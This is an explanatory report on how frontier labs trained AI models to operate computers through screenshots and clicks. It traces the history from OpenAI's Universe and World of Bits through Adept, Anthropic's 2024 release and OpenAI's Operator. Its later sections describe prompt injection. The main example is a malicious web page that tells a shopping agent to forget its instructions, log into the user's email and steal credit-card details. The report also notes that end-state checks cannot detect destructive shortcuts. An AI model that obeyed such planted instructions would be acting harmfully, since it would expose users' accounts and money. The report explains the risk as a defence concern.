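# Computer-use training at frontier AI labs: who pursued it, when, and why some waited

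## How a model is trained to use a computer

Computer use, in artificial intelligence, means that a model operates ordinary software the way a person does. It receives a picture of the screen and sends back mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. The software needs no special connection for AI because the model uses its graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, buttons, menus and text fields that a person sees. Some programs can be operated only this way. *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of older systems in finance and healthcare that other programs cannot reach directly.

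Frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable models, took up computer use at different times. OpenAI ran experiments from 2016, Anthropic released a computer-use model in October 2024, and OpenAI released one in January 2025. Outside observers have argued about why the work did not start sooner or move faster. Much of that argument depends on how the training works, especially how much a practice attempt costs and how often it succeeds.

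### One small task

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, reviewed OSWorld, a 2024 benchmark of several hundred short desktop tasks. In one OSWorld task, a presentation is already open in LibreOffice Impress, a free counterpart to PowerPoint, and the instruction is "Make a duplicate of the last two slides for me, please."

A current model might duplicate the last two slides of a presentation as follows. A control program sends the model the instruction and a screenshot. The model writes a little reasoning, noting that the slide thumbnails run down the left side and the last two are out of view. It then outputs a command to scroll that panel and take a new screenshot. The control program carries out the scroll and returns the screenshot, which now shows the last two thumbnails. The model clicks on one, Shift-clicks on the other, and checks another screenshot to confirm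 that both are highlighted. It opens the Slide menu, chooses the command to duplicate, and checks that two new thumbnails have appeared. Then it saves the file and replies in plain text, which ends the attempt.

Anthropic calls this cycle the agent loop. Its developer documentation page, *Computer use tool*, lists 17 actions that its model Claude can request, including taking a screenshot, clicking, typing, scrolling and zooming in on a region. Claude gives the position of a click in pixels, counted from the top left of the screenshot. It can request several actions in one turn and typically ends the batch with a screenshot. If one action fails, the control program should skip the rest, because each action depends on the one before it having worked; for example, text typed after a failed click may go into the wrong box.

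OSWorld scores only the machine's final state, so a model asked to duplicate slides could pass by using a Python script. The tasks are short. According to Epoch AI, the median task needs at least six actions, and most need fewer than ten.

### Pretraining, imitation and practice

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, and often images, from very large datasets. The resulting base model may have learned that presentation programs have a command for duplicating slides, but it has had little practice finding that command on a screen and clicking it. *OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) tested the leading general-purpose models on a benchmark of computer tasks. The best model completed 12.24% of them, while people completed about 72%. The models' main problems were difficulty locating things on the screen and limited knowledge of how particular programs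 work.

Labs can then train the model to imitate people. Software records people carrying out tasks, saving each screenshot and the action that followed, and the model learns to predict the action from the screenshot. Researchers call this behaviour cloning or, more broadly, supervised fine-tuning. Because the people recorded are competent, the recordings seldom show how to recover from a mistake such as opening the wrong menu. After one mistake, the model faces a screen that the demonstrators never saw, where it is more likely to make another. Hu and colleagues give the standard result that if a model errs with probability ε at each of H steps, the expected number of mistakes grows in proportion to Hε, but the damage can grow with H²ε in the worst case. Doubling the length of a task can then quadruple the damage.

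In reinforcement learning (RL), the model learns from practice instead of recordings. The model attempts a task, a program scores the result, and the training algorithm adjusts the model so that the actions in better-scoring attempts become more likely. A rollout is one complete attempt, from the instruction to the final state. An RL environment consists of the software, the tasks and the scoring program. In computer-use RL, the model practices on a real or simulated computer.

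In published work, the stages usually follow one another. In *CUA-Gym*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) first trained their model to imitate 3,578 successful attempts recorded from Claude Sonnet 4.6 rather than from people. They then ran RL on 10,858 tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, the corrected 2025 version of the benchmark, the smaller of their two models started at 54.5%, fell to about 53% after imitation and rose to 62.1% after RL. The whole gain in this case came from RL, though the starting model was already far better than anything available in 2024. Sager, Meyer and colleagues, in *A Comprehensive Survey of Agents for Computer Use*, found that early research centred on RL and that the field later moved towards large pretrained models and behaviour cloning.

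### The problem in formal terms

Researchers describe the task as a partially observable Markov decision process, which Hu and colleagues write as (S, A, O, T, Z, R, γ, H).

S is the set of true states of the machine, including files, memory and anything behind the visible window. A is the set of actions, such as a click at a given pixel. T gives the probability of each next state after an action, which is partly random because pages load at different speeds. O is the set of possible observations, mainly screenshots, and Z determines which observation a state produces. R is the reward, H is the maximum number of steps, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts later rewards.

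The process is "partially observable" because a screenshot leaves things out. It does not show the clipboard, for instance, or a second window behind the first. The model therefore has to choose each action from the whole history of what it has seen and done. Its rule for choosing, the policy π, takes the form π(aₜ | o₀, a₀, …, oₜ), and training looks for the policy with the highest expected total reward:

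J(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ R(sₜ, aₜ) ]

In computer use, nearly every term of that sum is zero. OSWorld's reward is sparse, meaning it comes only at the final step: 1 for success, sometimes a fraction for partial success, and 0 otherwise. An attempt with one wrong click among twenty can score the same as an attempt with twenty wrong clicks, and when an attempt succeeds, the reward doesn't indicate which clicks mattered.

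### What practice costs, compared with coding

Coding agents learn through similar practice, but in a text terminal, where the model reads files, edits them, runs tests and reads the output. The two kinds of rollout differ in speed, in how much data the model has to process, and in how much work it takes to reset the machine and check the result.

*The Rollout Infrastructure Tax in Coding-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Graviet, Pešut and colleagues, 2026) reports timings for coding rollouts of 150 actions. Excluding the time the model takes to compute its replies, a rollout lasted 23.4 to 42.5 seconds, depending on the type of machine, or 0.16 to 0.28 seconds per action. Graviet, Pešut and colleagues work for Daytona, which sells such machines, so their ranking of machine types should be treated with care, though this matters less for the overall range. Hu and colleagues put a single GUI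 step at 0.5 to 2 seconds, since programs have to redraw windows and wait for networks. On these figures, a GUI step takes roughly two to thirteen times as long as a coding action.

Whole computer-use rollouts take longer still. In *CUA-Universe* (2026), a project that trained agents on desktop tasks with a limit of 60 steps, rollouts averaged about five minutes. That figure includes the model's computing time, so it isn't directly comparable with the coding figure. *OSWorld-Human* (2025) found that model calls for planning and reflection took 75% to 94% of the time on OSWorld tasks. If that share holds for the five-minute rollouts, the machine accounts for only 18 to 75 seconds, and a faster model would cut much of the rest.

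Screenshots are one reason that running the model takes so much time. Models process text and images in units called tokens, and Anthropic's *Vision* documentation counts one token for every patch of 28 by 28 pixels. A 1920 by 1080 screen is 69 patches wide and 39 high, or 2,691 tokens. Older Claude models shrink the image first and use 1,560. OpenAI's *Image input token and cost calculator* gives 1,229 tokens for a smaller 1024 by 1024 image. At Anthropic's current rate, sixty full-size screenshots take about 161,000 tokens. Training systems therefore discard old screenshots. Wang and colleagues replaced them with short placeholders, and *CUA-Universe* kept a history of three frames. A terminal command often returns a few lines of text and a code for success or failure, although a long test log can also run to thousands of tokens.

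After each attempt, the training system has to restore the machine, or leftovers from one rollout will spoil the next. Coding tasks can often run in containers, light, isolated compartments on a shared operating system. Desktop tasks usually need a virtual machine, a complete simulated computer, which the system restores from a saved snapshot. *CUA-Sandbox* (2026) measured about 2.6 gigabytes of memory for each OSWorld machine. By reusing machines that were already running, the project cut this to about 0.8 gigabytes and tripled the number of environments it could process per second. Money and engineering effort can therefore close part of the gap between virtual machines and containers. Containers can also be slow. *RollArt* (2025), a study of large-scale agent training, recorded an average of 513 seconds per rollout when container environments timed out, and resets took 78% of that time.

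Live websites are worse for training because the lab does not control them. They require logins, limit visits and change their content. Wang and colleagues built 94 imitation web applications to avoid these problems.

The largest difference may be in checking the result. A verifiable reward is a score that a program computes from the outcome. In software the check often exists already, because programmers write tests for their own purposes, but people don't usually write tests for slide decks. Xie and colleagues needed 134 evaluation functions for 369 tasks, and some of these had to read a program's internal files to find out what the agent had changed. Wang and colleagues report that an expert takes hours to build a single task with its starting state and check, so they had AI coding agents write the tasks.

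One of their simpler checks scores a task in which the agent pads employee numbers in a spreadsheet with leading zeros. The scoring script first presses Ctrl+S, in case the agent forgot to save. It then gives 0.4 points for a correct formula in the first cell, up to 0.3 for the cells below, and up to 0.3 if each formula refers to the right row. Even a careful script like this checks only the end state, and Wang and colleagues concede that it cannot distinguish a clean edit from one that took destructive steps to reach the same result.

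For a full training run of their smaller model, Wang and colleagues kept 2,000 virtual machines available and used 192 graphics processors for about five days, or 23,040 processor-hours. Most of that computing went to rollouts. With 1,000 updates, 128 tasks per update and 16 attempts per task, the run would come to about two million attempts.

### When every attempt fails

Much recent computer-use RL relies on comparison within a group. The model attempts the same task several times, and the algorithm asks how each attempt did relative to the others. The usual formula for the advantage of attempt i, meaning how strongly training should favour it, is

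Aᵢ = (rᵢ − r̄) / s

where rᵢ is its reward, r̄ the average reward of the group and s the standard deviation. Suppose one attempt in eight succeeds. The average is 0.125 and the standard deviation about 0.33, so the success gets an advantage of about +2.6 and each failure about −0.4. The model shifts towards what the successful attempt did. If all eight fail, every reward equals the average, every advantage is zero, and the group teaches the model nothing. The same holds if all eight succeed. In both cases the lab has already paid for the rollouts.

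Duncun, Ellison and colleagues (2026), in *Follow the Mixed Groups*, give the probability that a group of G attempts contains both successes and failures, when each attempt succeeds with probability p:

1 − pᴳ − (1 − p)ᴳ

With eight attempts per group and five minutes per attempt, this works out as follows.

| Chance of success per attempt | Groups that teach something | Attempts per useful group | Machine time per useful group |
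|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 15% | 54 | 4.5 hours |
| 10% | 57% | 14 | 1.2 hours |
| 30% | 94% | 8.5 | 0.7 hours |
| 98% | 15% | 54 | 4.5 hours |

A model that starts at a 30% success rate therefore needs about a sixth as many attempts to produce a useful group as a model that starts at 2%. Larger groups do not close the gap. With 16 attempts per group at a 2% success rate, about 28% of groups contain a success, but each group takes twice as many attempts, and the number of attempts per useful group rises slightly, to 58.

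This is why a lab may gain by waiting. If it expects its next base model to start at 30%, and will train that model anyway for other purposes, practising with the present model at 2% looks like a poor use of computing power. But the table assumes that all tasks are equally hard. An average of 2% may include some tasks at 20% and many at zero, and a lab can choose to practise on the easier ones. Imitation can also raise the starting rate without a new base model, and partial credit, as in the spreadsheet example, separates attempts that would otherwise all score zero. Epoch AI's *OSWorld 2.0* page describes the use of partial credit in a newer benchmark, whose 108 tasks take a skilled person about 1.6 hours each and have many weighted checkpoints. A lab that waits also still has to build the environments and scoring programs, which pretraining does not supply.

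### Training delay and release delay

A lab may have no computer-use product because it has not yet trained the skill (a training delay) or because it has trained the skill and is withholding the product (a release delay). The public cannot tell which from the absence of a product alone. Weak base models and sparse rewards can explain a training delay, but not why a lab would hold back a model that already works.

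Security concerns might explain a delay. An agent that reads web pages and messages is exposed to prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in that material divert it from its user's task. Anthropic still warns developers that Claude will in some circumstances follow commands found in a web page or an image, even against the user's instructions. It advises them to keep login details away from Claude and to have a person confirm consequential actions. A lab that found this risk unacceptable could finish the training and keep the model in-house, or it could decide not to train at all, so a safety concern alone does not show whether the lab delayed training or only release.

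### How strong the public evidence is

Labs publish little about how they train their models, and the available evidence varies widely in strength. This section sorts it into four grades.

| Grade | What is public | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Stated RL | The lab says that it used reinforcement learning for computer use | How much, on which tasks, and in which released models |
| Stated training | The lab says that it trained the skill but names no method | Whether the training was imitation, RL or both |
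| Implied training | A product or a benchmark score that would be hard to explain without training | The method, the date and the scale |
| Suggested training | Press reports, purchases or patents | Whether the training took place at all |

The paper by Wang and colleagues counts as stated RL for Alibaba because many of them work on the company's Qwen team. But it describes a research run and does not establish that Alibaba's commercial models were trained the same way. Anthropic's documentation is a good case of implied training. It says that the format of computer-use actions is built into Claude and that developers cannot change it. Claude could hardly have learned a fixed format without examples in its training, but the documentation does not show whether those examples came from recordings or from practice.

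A benchmark score alone also counts as implied training, whatever else a lab has published about its methods. OpenAI reported that its Computer-Using Agent, which works from screen pixels with a mouse and keyboard, completed 58.1% of the tasks in WebArena, a benchmark of browser tasks. That score measures ability, not how the model was trained, because better pretraining, more imitation or more RL could each have raised it.

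Outsiders' accounts are no more reliable than the statements they are based on. Hu and colleagues write that OpenAI combined training on human feedback with RL in interactive environments, and that Anthropic relied on human feedback and Constitutional AI. For Anthropic, they cite the 2024 product announcement and a 2022 paper on Constitutional AI, a method for shaping a model's general conduct. This is weak evidence of how Claude learned to use a computer, especially since the paper came out two years before the product. Purchases need similar caution as evidence of training, because a lab can buy a simulated office suite to test a model as easily as to train one.

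## Early attempts and why they were dropped, 2016 to 2023

OpenAI first tried to train agents to use a computer through its screen, keyboard and mouse in 2016, about eight years before Anthropic released its computer-use model. By April 2018 it had replaced the training software with a collection of video games. DeepMind took up the same kind of task in 2022, and the start-up Adept raised hundreds of millions of dollars to build a commercial version. People who took part have given different reasons why the early work stalled. Some blame slow and unreliable training software or a shortage of human demonstrations, and others blame the lack of a language model to start from.

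### Universe

On 5 December 2016 OpenAI released Universe, a free collection of programs for agents to practice on through one common interface. According to the launch post, OpenAI's *Universe* (2016), each program ran in a container with a remote-desktop server. The agent saw the screen and used the keyboard and mouse through that server, and it got its reward through a separate channel. Because the agent needed no access to a program's code, OpenAI could in principle turn any program into an RL environment, including a spreadsheet or a photo editor.

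Expectations for the platform were high. Jack Clark (2016) wrote in *Issue 19* of the newsletter *Import AI* that environments and computation had replaced static datasets as the strategic battleground of AI. MIT Technology Review reported that Ilya Sutskever, one of OpenAI's founders, expected the platform to lead to fundamental advances. The platform's credits list Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, under both "initial agent results" and "RL baselines", so at least one of Anthropic's founders had worked on the problem directly.

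The collection was mostly games. It included 1,000 Flash games, but only 100 had a reward function, because each game stored its score differently. OpenAI trained a neural network to read the score off the screen instead. The collection also included 80 small browser tasks, and OpenAI had begun work on more realistic ones, such as searching for a flight on a recorded copy of a booking site.

In the first results, RL did better on games than on some browser tasks. It learned Pong in about an hour and worked on several racing games after some standard adjustments. On some browser tasks, the agent rarely stumbled on the actions that led to a reward, which OpenAI called a difficult exploration problem. Behaviour cloning from human demonstrations solved those tasks. OpenAI had designed the full collection to be beyond the methods of the day, hoping it would drive progress as the ImageNet dataset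 had for image recognition.

### World of Bits

The browser tasks became a separate research project led by Andrej Karpathy, then at OpenAI, with collaborators including Tianlin Shi and Percy Liang. In *World of Bits* (2017), Shi and colleagues set out to build a platform where agents could learn to use the web with a keyboard and mouse.

The simplest part was Mini World of Bits (MiniWoB). Each task has a very small web page and a written instruction, and a program scores the result. The easiest tasks require clicking a particular button, and the harder ones include replying to a contact in a simulated email program. OpenAI compared the set to MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that researchers use to try out image-recognition methods before moving to harder problems.

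To create tasks closer to real use, Shi and colleagues had crowdworkers write questions and record themselves answering them on real websites. The researchers saved the web traffic from these sessions and replayed it offline, so every agent got the same site and none could book a real flight. This avoided the live-website problems that labs still face, but the copies were approximate because they contained only what had been recorded.

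Shi and colleagues trained agents with behaviour cloning and RL, and the agents learned to complete a range of the tasks. But their paper concluded that "the gap between agents and humans remains large", as quoted in The Decoder's *OpenAI's new agent moves its 2017 vision for AI closer to reality*. *A Data-Driven Approach for Learning to Control Computers*, a later DeepMind paper by Humphreys, Raposo and colleagues (2022), reports that the 2017 project collected 17 hours of human data, and that agents trained only to imitate it solved just 5% more tasks than an agent acting at random.

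### Two explanations for stopping

In *Retro Contest* (2018), the post announcing Universe's replacement, OpenAI wrote that it had not been able to get good results with Universe because its environments ran asynchronously, could run only in real time, and were often unreliable at reading the state of a game from the screen.

OpenAI's *Universe* ran programs asynchronously, meaning that they did not wait for the agent. According to the instructions in its code repository, an agent cannot take "thinking breaks", because the program keeps running while the agent computes its next action. Running in real time also made practice slow. OpenAI's launch post had described standard RL training as tens of millions of trials. At ten seconds each, ten million trials would take a little over three years on one machine, or about twelve days on a hundred. A game emulator that can run faster than real time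 shortens this considerably.

These engineering faults explain why OpenAI abandoned the platform, but not why it dropped web tasks. OpenAI's replacement, *Gym Retro*, covers only classic video games, and the 2018 post gives no reason for leaving out the browser.

Karpathy gave a different explanation in an October 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*. He said that he had always doubted that games would lead to general intelligence and had wanted an agent that could do knowledge work, such as accounting. But he thought the attempt came "way too early" and that the team should not have been working on it. An agent that starts with no knowledge and clicks at random almost never earns a reward, so it uses enormous amounts of computing power and learns nothing. He said the agent lacked the "power of representation" that comes from pretraining.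 Today's computer-use agents start from a large language model.

This is an extreme case of the sparse-reward problem from the previous section, with a starting success rate close to zero. OpenAI's report of exploration problems in 2016 supports Karpathy's account. But he was looking back after nine years, when language models were already known to have worked, and his account combines two claims. He says that RL from scratch could not have succeeded on these tasks, and that an agent needs a language model before it can learn to use a computer at all. Later work on the same small tasks can be used to test both claims.

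### What worked without a language model

Researchers soon found ways around the sparse rewards. In *Learning to Navigate the Web*, Gur, Rueckert and colleagues (2018) reached a 100% success rate on several difficult World of Bits tasks using RL without human demonstrations. Their training system generated its own practice instructions, and they tested the agent on forms with up to 100 elements and 14 million possible instructions. The agent had an easier job than a person, though, because, as Humphreys and colleagues point out, it could act directly on the elements of a page without finding them on the screen and moving a mouse to them.

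The DeepMind team went back to the keyboard and mouse. They used MiniWoB++, an extended, 104-task version of the 2017 benchmark, and paid 77 people to record more than 2.4 million demonstrations. The recordings total about 6,300 hours, or roughly nine seconds each, which shows how small the tasks are.

Their agent was a new neural network with no pretrained language model. It learned by behaviour cloning and RL at the same time, weighted equally, and matched the average human score across the 104 tasks. Neither method came close to this result alone.

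Humphreys and colleagues concluded that earlier work had mainly lacked data. When they trained the agent on a thousandth of the demonstrations, about six hours' worth, it did no better than with RL alone. Performance kept rising as they added more demonstrations, up to the full set, which was about 400 times the size of the 2017 collection. They ran each condition only once, so small differences could be due to chance, but the effect of adding data was large and consistent.

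This suggests that someone could have made progress in 2017 without a language model. At an assumed $15 an hour, the 6,300 hours of recorded work would have cost about $95,000, which OpenAI could have afforded. The computing power and network designs of 2017 were weaker, so the same data might not have produced the same result, but the World of Bits paper already contained the idea of combining imitation with RL.

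The DeepMind agent, however, received the page's document object model (DOM) as well as its pixels. The DOM is the browser's structured list of every element on the page, with its text and position. Performance fell by 75% when the researchers removed the DOM, and by less when they removed the pixels. The work was only partly computer use as this report uses the term, because the agent depended on information that a screenshot doesn't contain and that much desktop software doesn't provide.

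The agent also barely had to write. For each task, it chose what to enter from a list of text strings it might need, such as a name or a city. Humphreys and colleagues supplied the list so that the agent wouldn't have to learn to produce language from sparse rewards. In a separate test without the list, the agent found another way to fill in forms: it highlighted words in the instruction and dragged them into the right box, which works only when the answer is already on the screen.

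It scored zero on two tasks. One was a memory game in which buttons lit up faster than the agent could observe them. In the other, it had to find and delete a file by typing commands in a Unix terminal, which most of the human participants also had to learn how to do first. The researchers could not explain why it failed the terminal task.

So Karpathy was right about RL on its own, at least with keyboard and mouse. His stronger claim, that the representations have to come first, does not hold for tasks this small, but it is more convincing for ordinary software. The DeepMind team needed about 23,000 demonstrations per task for web pages a person can handle in seconds, and acknowledged that MiniWoB++ leaves out the difficulty of working out what a user wants. Collecting that many demonstrations for every feature of every program would be impractical. A language model has already learned much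 of what an agent would have to learn from those demonstrations, including what programs are for and how people phrase requests.

### Adept

David Luan led engineering at OpenAI and then worked on large language models at Google before co-founding Adept in 2022 to build a model that could use every existing piece of software. He explained his reasons in Latent Space's *Why Google failed to make GPT-3*, an interview from early 2024. Like Karpathy, he thought that starting from nothing with RL had been a mistake, "a pretty terrible way to get there quickly". He saw a language model as a shortcut because it had already learned to imitate what people had written. He thought the next step was to combine that with the lessons of the RL period.

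Luan also argued that agents had to use screens. Many programs offer an API, which lets other software operate them, but hardly any office task can be done from start to finish through APIs alone. An agent that uses the screen can also learn from recordings of people at work. Adept needed a model that could read screens quickly, but most image models of the time had been trained mainly on photographs, so it trained its own on charts, tables, invoices and user interfaces.

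In September 2022, Adept showed its first model, ACT-1, which worked in a web browser. It released the smaller models Persimmon-8B and Fuyu-8B in 2023, along with a public tool for automating browser tasks. According to *Adept's UI-first agent strategy*, investor research by Sacra, the company raised $350 million in March 2023 from backers including Microsoft, Nvidia and Workday.

Adept did not stay independent for long. *Claude Controls Computers*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Amazon hired Adept's leaders and some of its staff in July 2024. Cost seems a more likely reason than weak demand, though this is an inference. Adept was paying to train its own base models, and Luan expected the largest companies to spend so much on theirs that ordinary ones would become a commodity. Demand seemed strong, since he had said a few months before the hiring that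 Adept had no capacity left for new customers that quarter.

At least one well-funded company, Adept, trained models for computer use between World of Bits and 2024. Its published approach relied on pretraining and recordings of people, and there is much less evidence that it used RL.

### Whose method do the patents describe?

Some of Adept's technology has since appeared in a group of US patents, owned by Anthropic, on training agents to operate software. One of them, *Generation of agentic trajectories for training artificial intelligence agents* (Zarkesh, Lukyantseva et al., 2025), describes a program that collects training data by sitting between a person and the software they are using. It intercepts each click or keystroke, saves the state of the screen before the action takes effect, and translates the action into a command that a machine could repeat. The pairs of saved screens and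 commands serve as training examples for behaviour cloning.

The essay *How Anthropic Trained Computer Use* says Anthropic trained the computer-use model it released in October 2024 with a three-stage pipeline of interception, translation and "synthetic expansion", in which a stronger model turns each recording into dozens of new examples. The show notes to The Best Practice's *The Secret Behind Anthropic's Agentic AI Patent* connect a related patent to Adept and Amazon.

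The dates and names on the patents support the second account.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 20 March 2024 | Five provisional applications, with titles such as "Fuyu-8B" and "Adept Experiments" |
| 25 April 2024 | Three more, including "Adept Recorder" |
| July 2024 | Amazon hires Adept's leaders and some staff |
| 7 October 2024 | Full application for the training-data patent, with nine inventors including Luan |
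| October 2024 | Anthropic releases its computer-use model |
| 7 October 2025 | Grant of the patent, with Anthropic as its owner |

This patent relies on eight provisional applications, which are early filings that secure a date for an invention. All eight date from the months before the Amazon deal, and five have "Adept" in the title. The patent's background section contains Adept's description of itself, including the sentence "That is why we are starting Adept". A related patent granted in May 2026, *Magnitude invariant multimodal agent for efficient image-text interface automation* (Hawthorne, Kirazci and colleagues, 2026), relies on the same eight filings. Its twelve inventors include all seven people who wrote Adept's 2023 post on Fuyu-8B.

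Patent ownership is weak evidence of who invented something, because companies buy and sell patents. The patent-research firm GreyB credits Anthropic with 22 applications filed between 2017 and 2020, on subjects such as speech recognition, but Anthropic was founded in 2021. If GreyB's list is correct, Anthropic must have acquired the rights to those applications from someone else.

The method in the training-data patent is therefore Adept's, but the patent does not show whether Anthropic ever used it. The printed patent lists the owner at the time of grant, but not when or from whom Anthropic obtained the rights. A dated assignment record would help. If Anthropic acquired the rights well before October 2024, it could have used the method for its first release. If it acquired them in 2025, the patent has little bearing on how that model was trained. Amazon was also a major investor in Anthropic,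 so the rights may have passed through Amazon, but the investment does not prove that.

The essay also goes further than the patent's twenty claims, the numbered statements that define what a patent legally protects. The claims cover interception and translation, and one covers notes in which users explain their thinking, but none covers synthetic expansion by a stronger model. Even if Anthropic had used the whole pipeline, that would be evidence of imitation learning. The claims describe no rewarded practice, so they do not help date Anthropic's first use of computer-use RL. Under the grades set out earlier, the patent is at most suggested training for Anthropic. For Adept, it is a direct description of a method by the people who developed it.

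### World of Bits 2

OpenAI kept the goal after the project ended. In 2025 it released ChatGPT agent, a product for carrying out tasks online. Casey Chu, who helped build it, said the work had "a very long lineage" going back to about 2017. The Decoder reported that the agent's computer-use part was codenamed "World of Bits 2".

The name shows that the team saw itself as continuing the earlier work, but not that OpenAI had trained agents on screens throughout the years in between. In 2021 OpenAI built WebGPT, a language model that searched the web and followed links through a special text interface, without a mouse or screenshots. Humphreys and colleagues describe WebGPT as the language-model project closest to their own work.

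By 2025 OpenAI had changed the starting point for training in the way Karpathy thought necessary. Issa Fulford, another member of the team, said that a model must already be able to complete tasks at a basic level before RL begins. OpenAI could connect an agent to hundreds of environments at once in 2016, while The Decoder describes training the new agent across hundreds of thousands of virtual machines. Chu guessed that training used something like 100,000 times as much computing power as in the original project.

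## Anthropic releases first and OpenAI waits, October 2024 to January 2025

On 22 October 2024 Anthropic released a version of Claude that could operate a desktop computer from screenshots. Google followed in December with a browser agent for small groups of users, and OpenAI released its own agent on 23 January 2025. The Information had reported as early as February 2024 that OpenAI was building an agent to take over a customer's device. In January 2025 the same outlet reported that OpenAI was delaying the release because it feared prompt injection. By then, one of OpenAI's founders had publicly criticised Anthropic for going ahead with its release.

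### What Anthropic disclosed

The new model was an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and developers could try its computer skills in a public beta. Most of the public information about how it learned these skills comes from Anthropic's launch post, *Developing a computer use model*. The company trained Claude on a few simple programs, such as a calculator and a text editor, and kept it off the internet during training for safety reasons. The researchers were surprised by how quickly the skill carried over to other software.

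Much of the difficulty was aiming the mouse. Anthropic said that training Claude to count pixels accurately was critical, because a model that counts badly may identify the right button and still miss it. Anthropic compared this to the trouble language models often have counting the A's in "banana".

The quick generalisation fits Karpathy and Luan's view that a computer-use agent should start from a capable language model. Claude could learn almost nothing about booking sites from a calculator, so it must have learned most of what it knew about them elsewhere. If training on a few programs was enough, it may also have been fairly cheap by the autumn of 2024. Finding a method that worked took longer, and Anthropic described a great deal of trial and error before the breakthrough. Erik Schluntz, an engineer who worked on the feature, recalled in Latent Space's *The new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Computer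 Use, and Building SOTA Agents* that he came back from a holiday to find everyone saying "computer use works".

Claude completed 14.9% of OSWorld tasks, against 7.7% for the next-best model that also relied on screenshots. The 12.24% in the original OSWorld paper belongs to a different category because that model read a text description of the screen. Anthropic's *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum* explains that the 14.9% came from attempts of the standard length, 15 steps. With a better prompt and up to 50 steps, Claude reached 22.0%, the higher figure in Anthropic's *Introducing computer use, a new Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and Claude 3.5 Haiku* (2024).

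Claude could not yet drag or zoom, and because it saw the screen as a series of screenshots, it could miss a notification that appeared between them. While Anthropic's staff were recording demonstrations for the launch, Claude accidentally stopped a long screen recording and lost the footage. In another demonstration, it broke off from a coding task to look at photographs of Yellowstone National Park.

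Anthropic wrote of "training" in the post but never mentioned reinforcement learning, so the post counts as stated training under the grades set out earlier. The details fit either imitation or reinforcement learning. Claude could have learned where to click by imitating recordings of people, or from a program that rewarded clicks on the right button. Anthropic observed Claude correcting itself and retrying when it met an obstacle. This hints at practice more than imitation, but a good language model might do it without such practice. A Latent Space host told listeners that they would not discuss how Anthropic had trained the new model because that was still confidential.

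### The case for releasing early

Anthropic argued that computer use mainly makes it easier for a model to apply the abilities it already has and does little to increase them. The company was therefore more concerned about present-day harms than future ones.

Anthropic assessed the upgraded model under its Responsible Scaling Policy, which assigns each model an AI Safety Level and applies stricter safeguards at higher levels. The model stayed at Level 2. Anthropic expected later models to need Level 3 or 4 safeguards because they would present catastrophic risks, which computer use might make worse. It therefore judged it better to introduce computer use while models were still at Level 2, and "begin grappling with any safety issues before the stakes are too high", than to add it for the first time to a model that was already dangerous.

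This argument applies to training as well as release. A lab that accepts it has a safety reason to teach computer use early, whereas outsiders who say that safety concerns slowed computer use down usually see safety as a reason to wait.

Anthropic also limited what it released. Willison (2024) noted on launch day, in *Initial explorations of Anthropic's new Computer Use capability*, that developers had to provide the computer themselves. Anthropic supplied an example setup that ran in an isolated container. Schluntz said the company wanted the default to be safe because the model "can do anything", though users quickly modified the setup to run on their own desktops.

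Anthropic built classifiers, programs that flag suspected misuse. With a US election two weeks away, it also steered Claude away from posting on social media, registering web domains and dealing with government websites. According to AI Agent Index's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024-10-22)*, the American and British AI safety institutes tested the model before release. On prompt injection, Anthropic's post mostly offered a warning and advice on precautions, with no figure for how often attacks succeeded.

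### OpenAI's reported delay

The report on OpenAI's agent appeared on 7 February 2024, more than eight months before Anthropic's release (Reuters, *OpenAI developing software that operates devices, automates tasks*, 2024). It relied on one person with knowledge of the work, who described an agent that would click, move the cursor and type, for instance to copy data from a document into a spreadsheet or to fill out expense reports.

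On 13 November, three weeks after that release, OpenAI's leaders told staff that they would launch the agent, codenamed Operator, in January, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Nears Launch of AI Agent Tool to Automate Tasks for Users* (2024). They planned to offer it as a research preview and to developers through OpenAI's API. A general-purpose tool for web browsers was the closest to completion of the company's several agent projects.

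Google released its agent, Project Mariner, to small groups of users in December 2024, while OpenAI waited. The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly launching ChatGPT's first browser agent "Operator" this week* (2024) had described Project Jarvis, a Chrome-based assistant for shopping and travel booking that Google planned to launch that month. Mariner is presumably the same project under another name. It scored up to 90.5% on WebVoyager, a benchmark of fairly simple tasks on live sites such as Amazon and Google Maps, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Operator and Computer-Using Agent bring autonomous AI agents closer to reality*. This report treats that score as implying that Google trained for computer use.

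On 14 December, OpenAI co-founder Wojciech Zaremba wrote that Anthropic had released a computer-using agent "without any safety mitigations", in a post on X quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI Operator leak suggests it's coming to the ChatGPT Mac app soon*. He added, "I can only imagine the negative reactions if OpenAI made a similar release".

In early January, The Information reported that OpenAI had not yet released its agent because of prompt injection. Landymore retells the report's main example in *There's a Fascinating Reason OpenAI Is Afraid to Launch Its AI-Powered "Agents"*. A user asks the agent to buy something online, and the agent lands on a malicious site that tells it to forget its instructions, log into the user's email and steal credit card details. An OpenAI employee said that an agent controlling a computer faces more such attacks than a chatbot and can do more damage if one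 succeeds. Some OpenAI staff were taken aback by the "laissez faire" attitude of Anthropic, which knew of the risk and had mostly just advised developers to keep Claude away from sensitive data.

The dates complicate the explanation that fear of prompt injection delayed OpenAI. By mid-November, OpenAI's leaders had named January as the launch month, and the preview came out on schedule. If the fear did cause a delay, OpenAI had probably included it in the schedule by then. OpenAI may also have been considering a 2025 launch before Anthropic's release. Kobie reports in *OpenAI could be plotting a foray into the world of AI agents* that OpenAI's Kevin Weil said in October 2024 that agents would reach the mainstream in 2025. No public report gives an earlier launch date that OpenAI missed.

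OpenAI had planned to release the developer version in January but released it on 11 March 2025, still only as a preview for selected developers. The company warned that developers could change the agent's standing instructions, which makes safeguards easier to bypass, and could run it outside a browser, where a successful prompt injection might do more harm. These are the kind of risks The Information had described, though OpenAI did not say they caused the delay.

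### Operator and the Computer-Using Agent

Operator ran in a browser on OpenAI's servers. At first, only US subscribers to ChatGPT Pro, which cost $200 a month, could use it (Willison, 2025, *Introducing Operator*). OpenAI called the model behind it the Computer-Using Agent (CUA).

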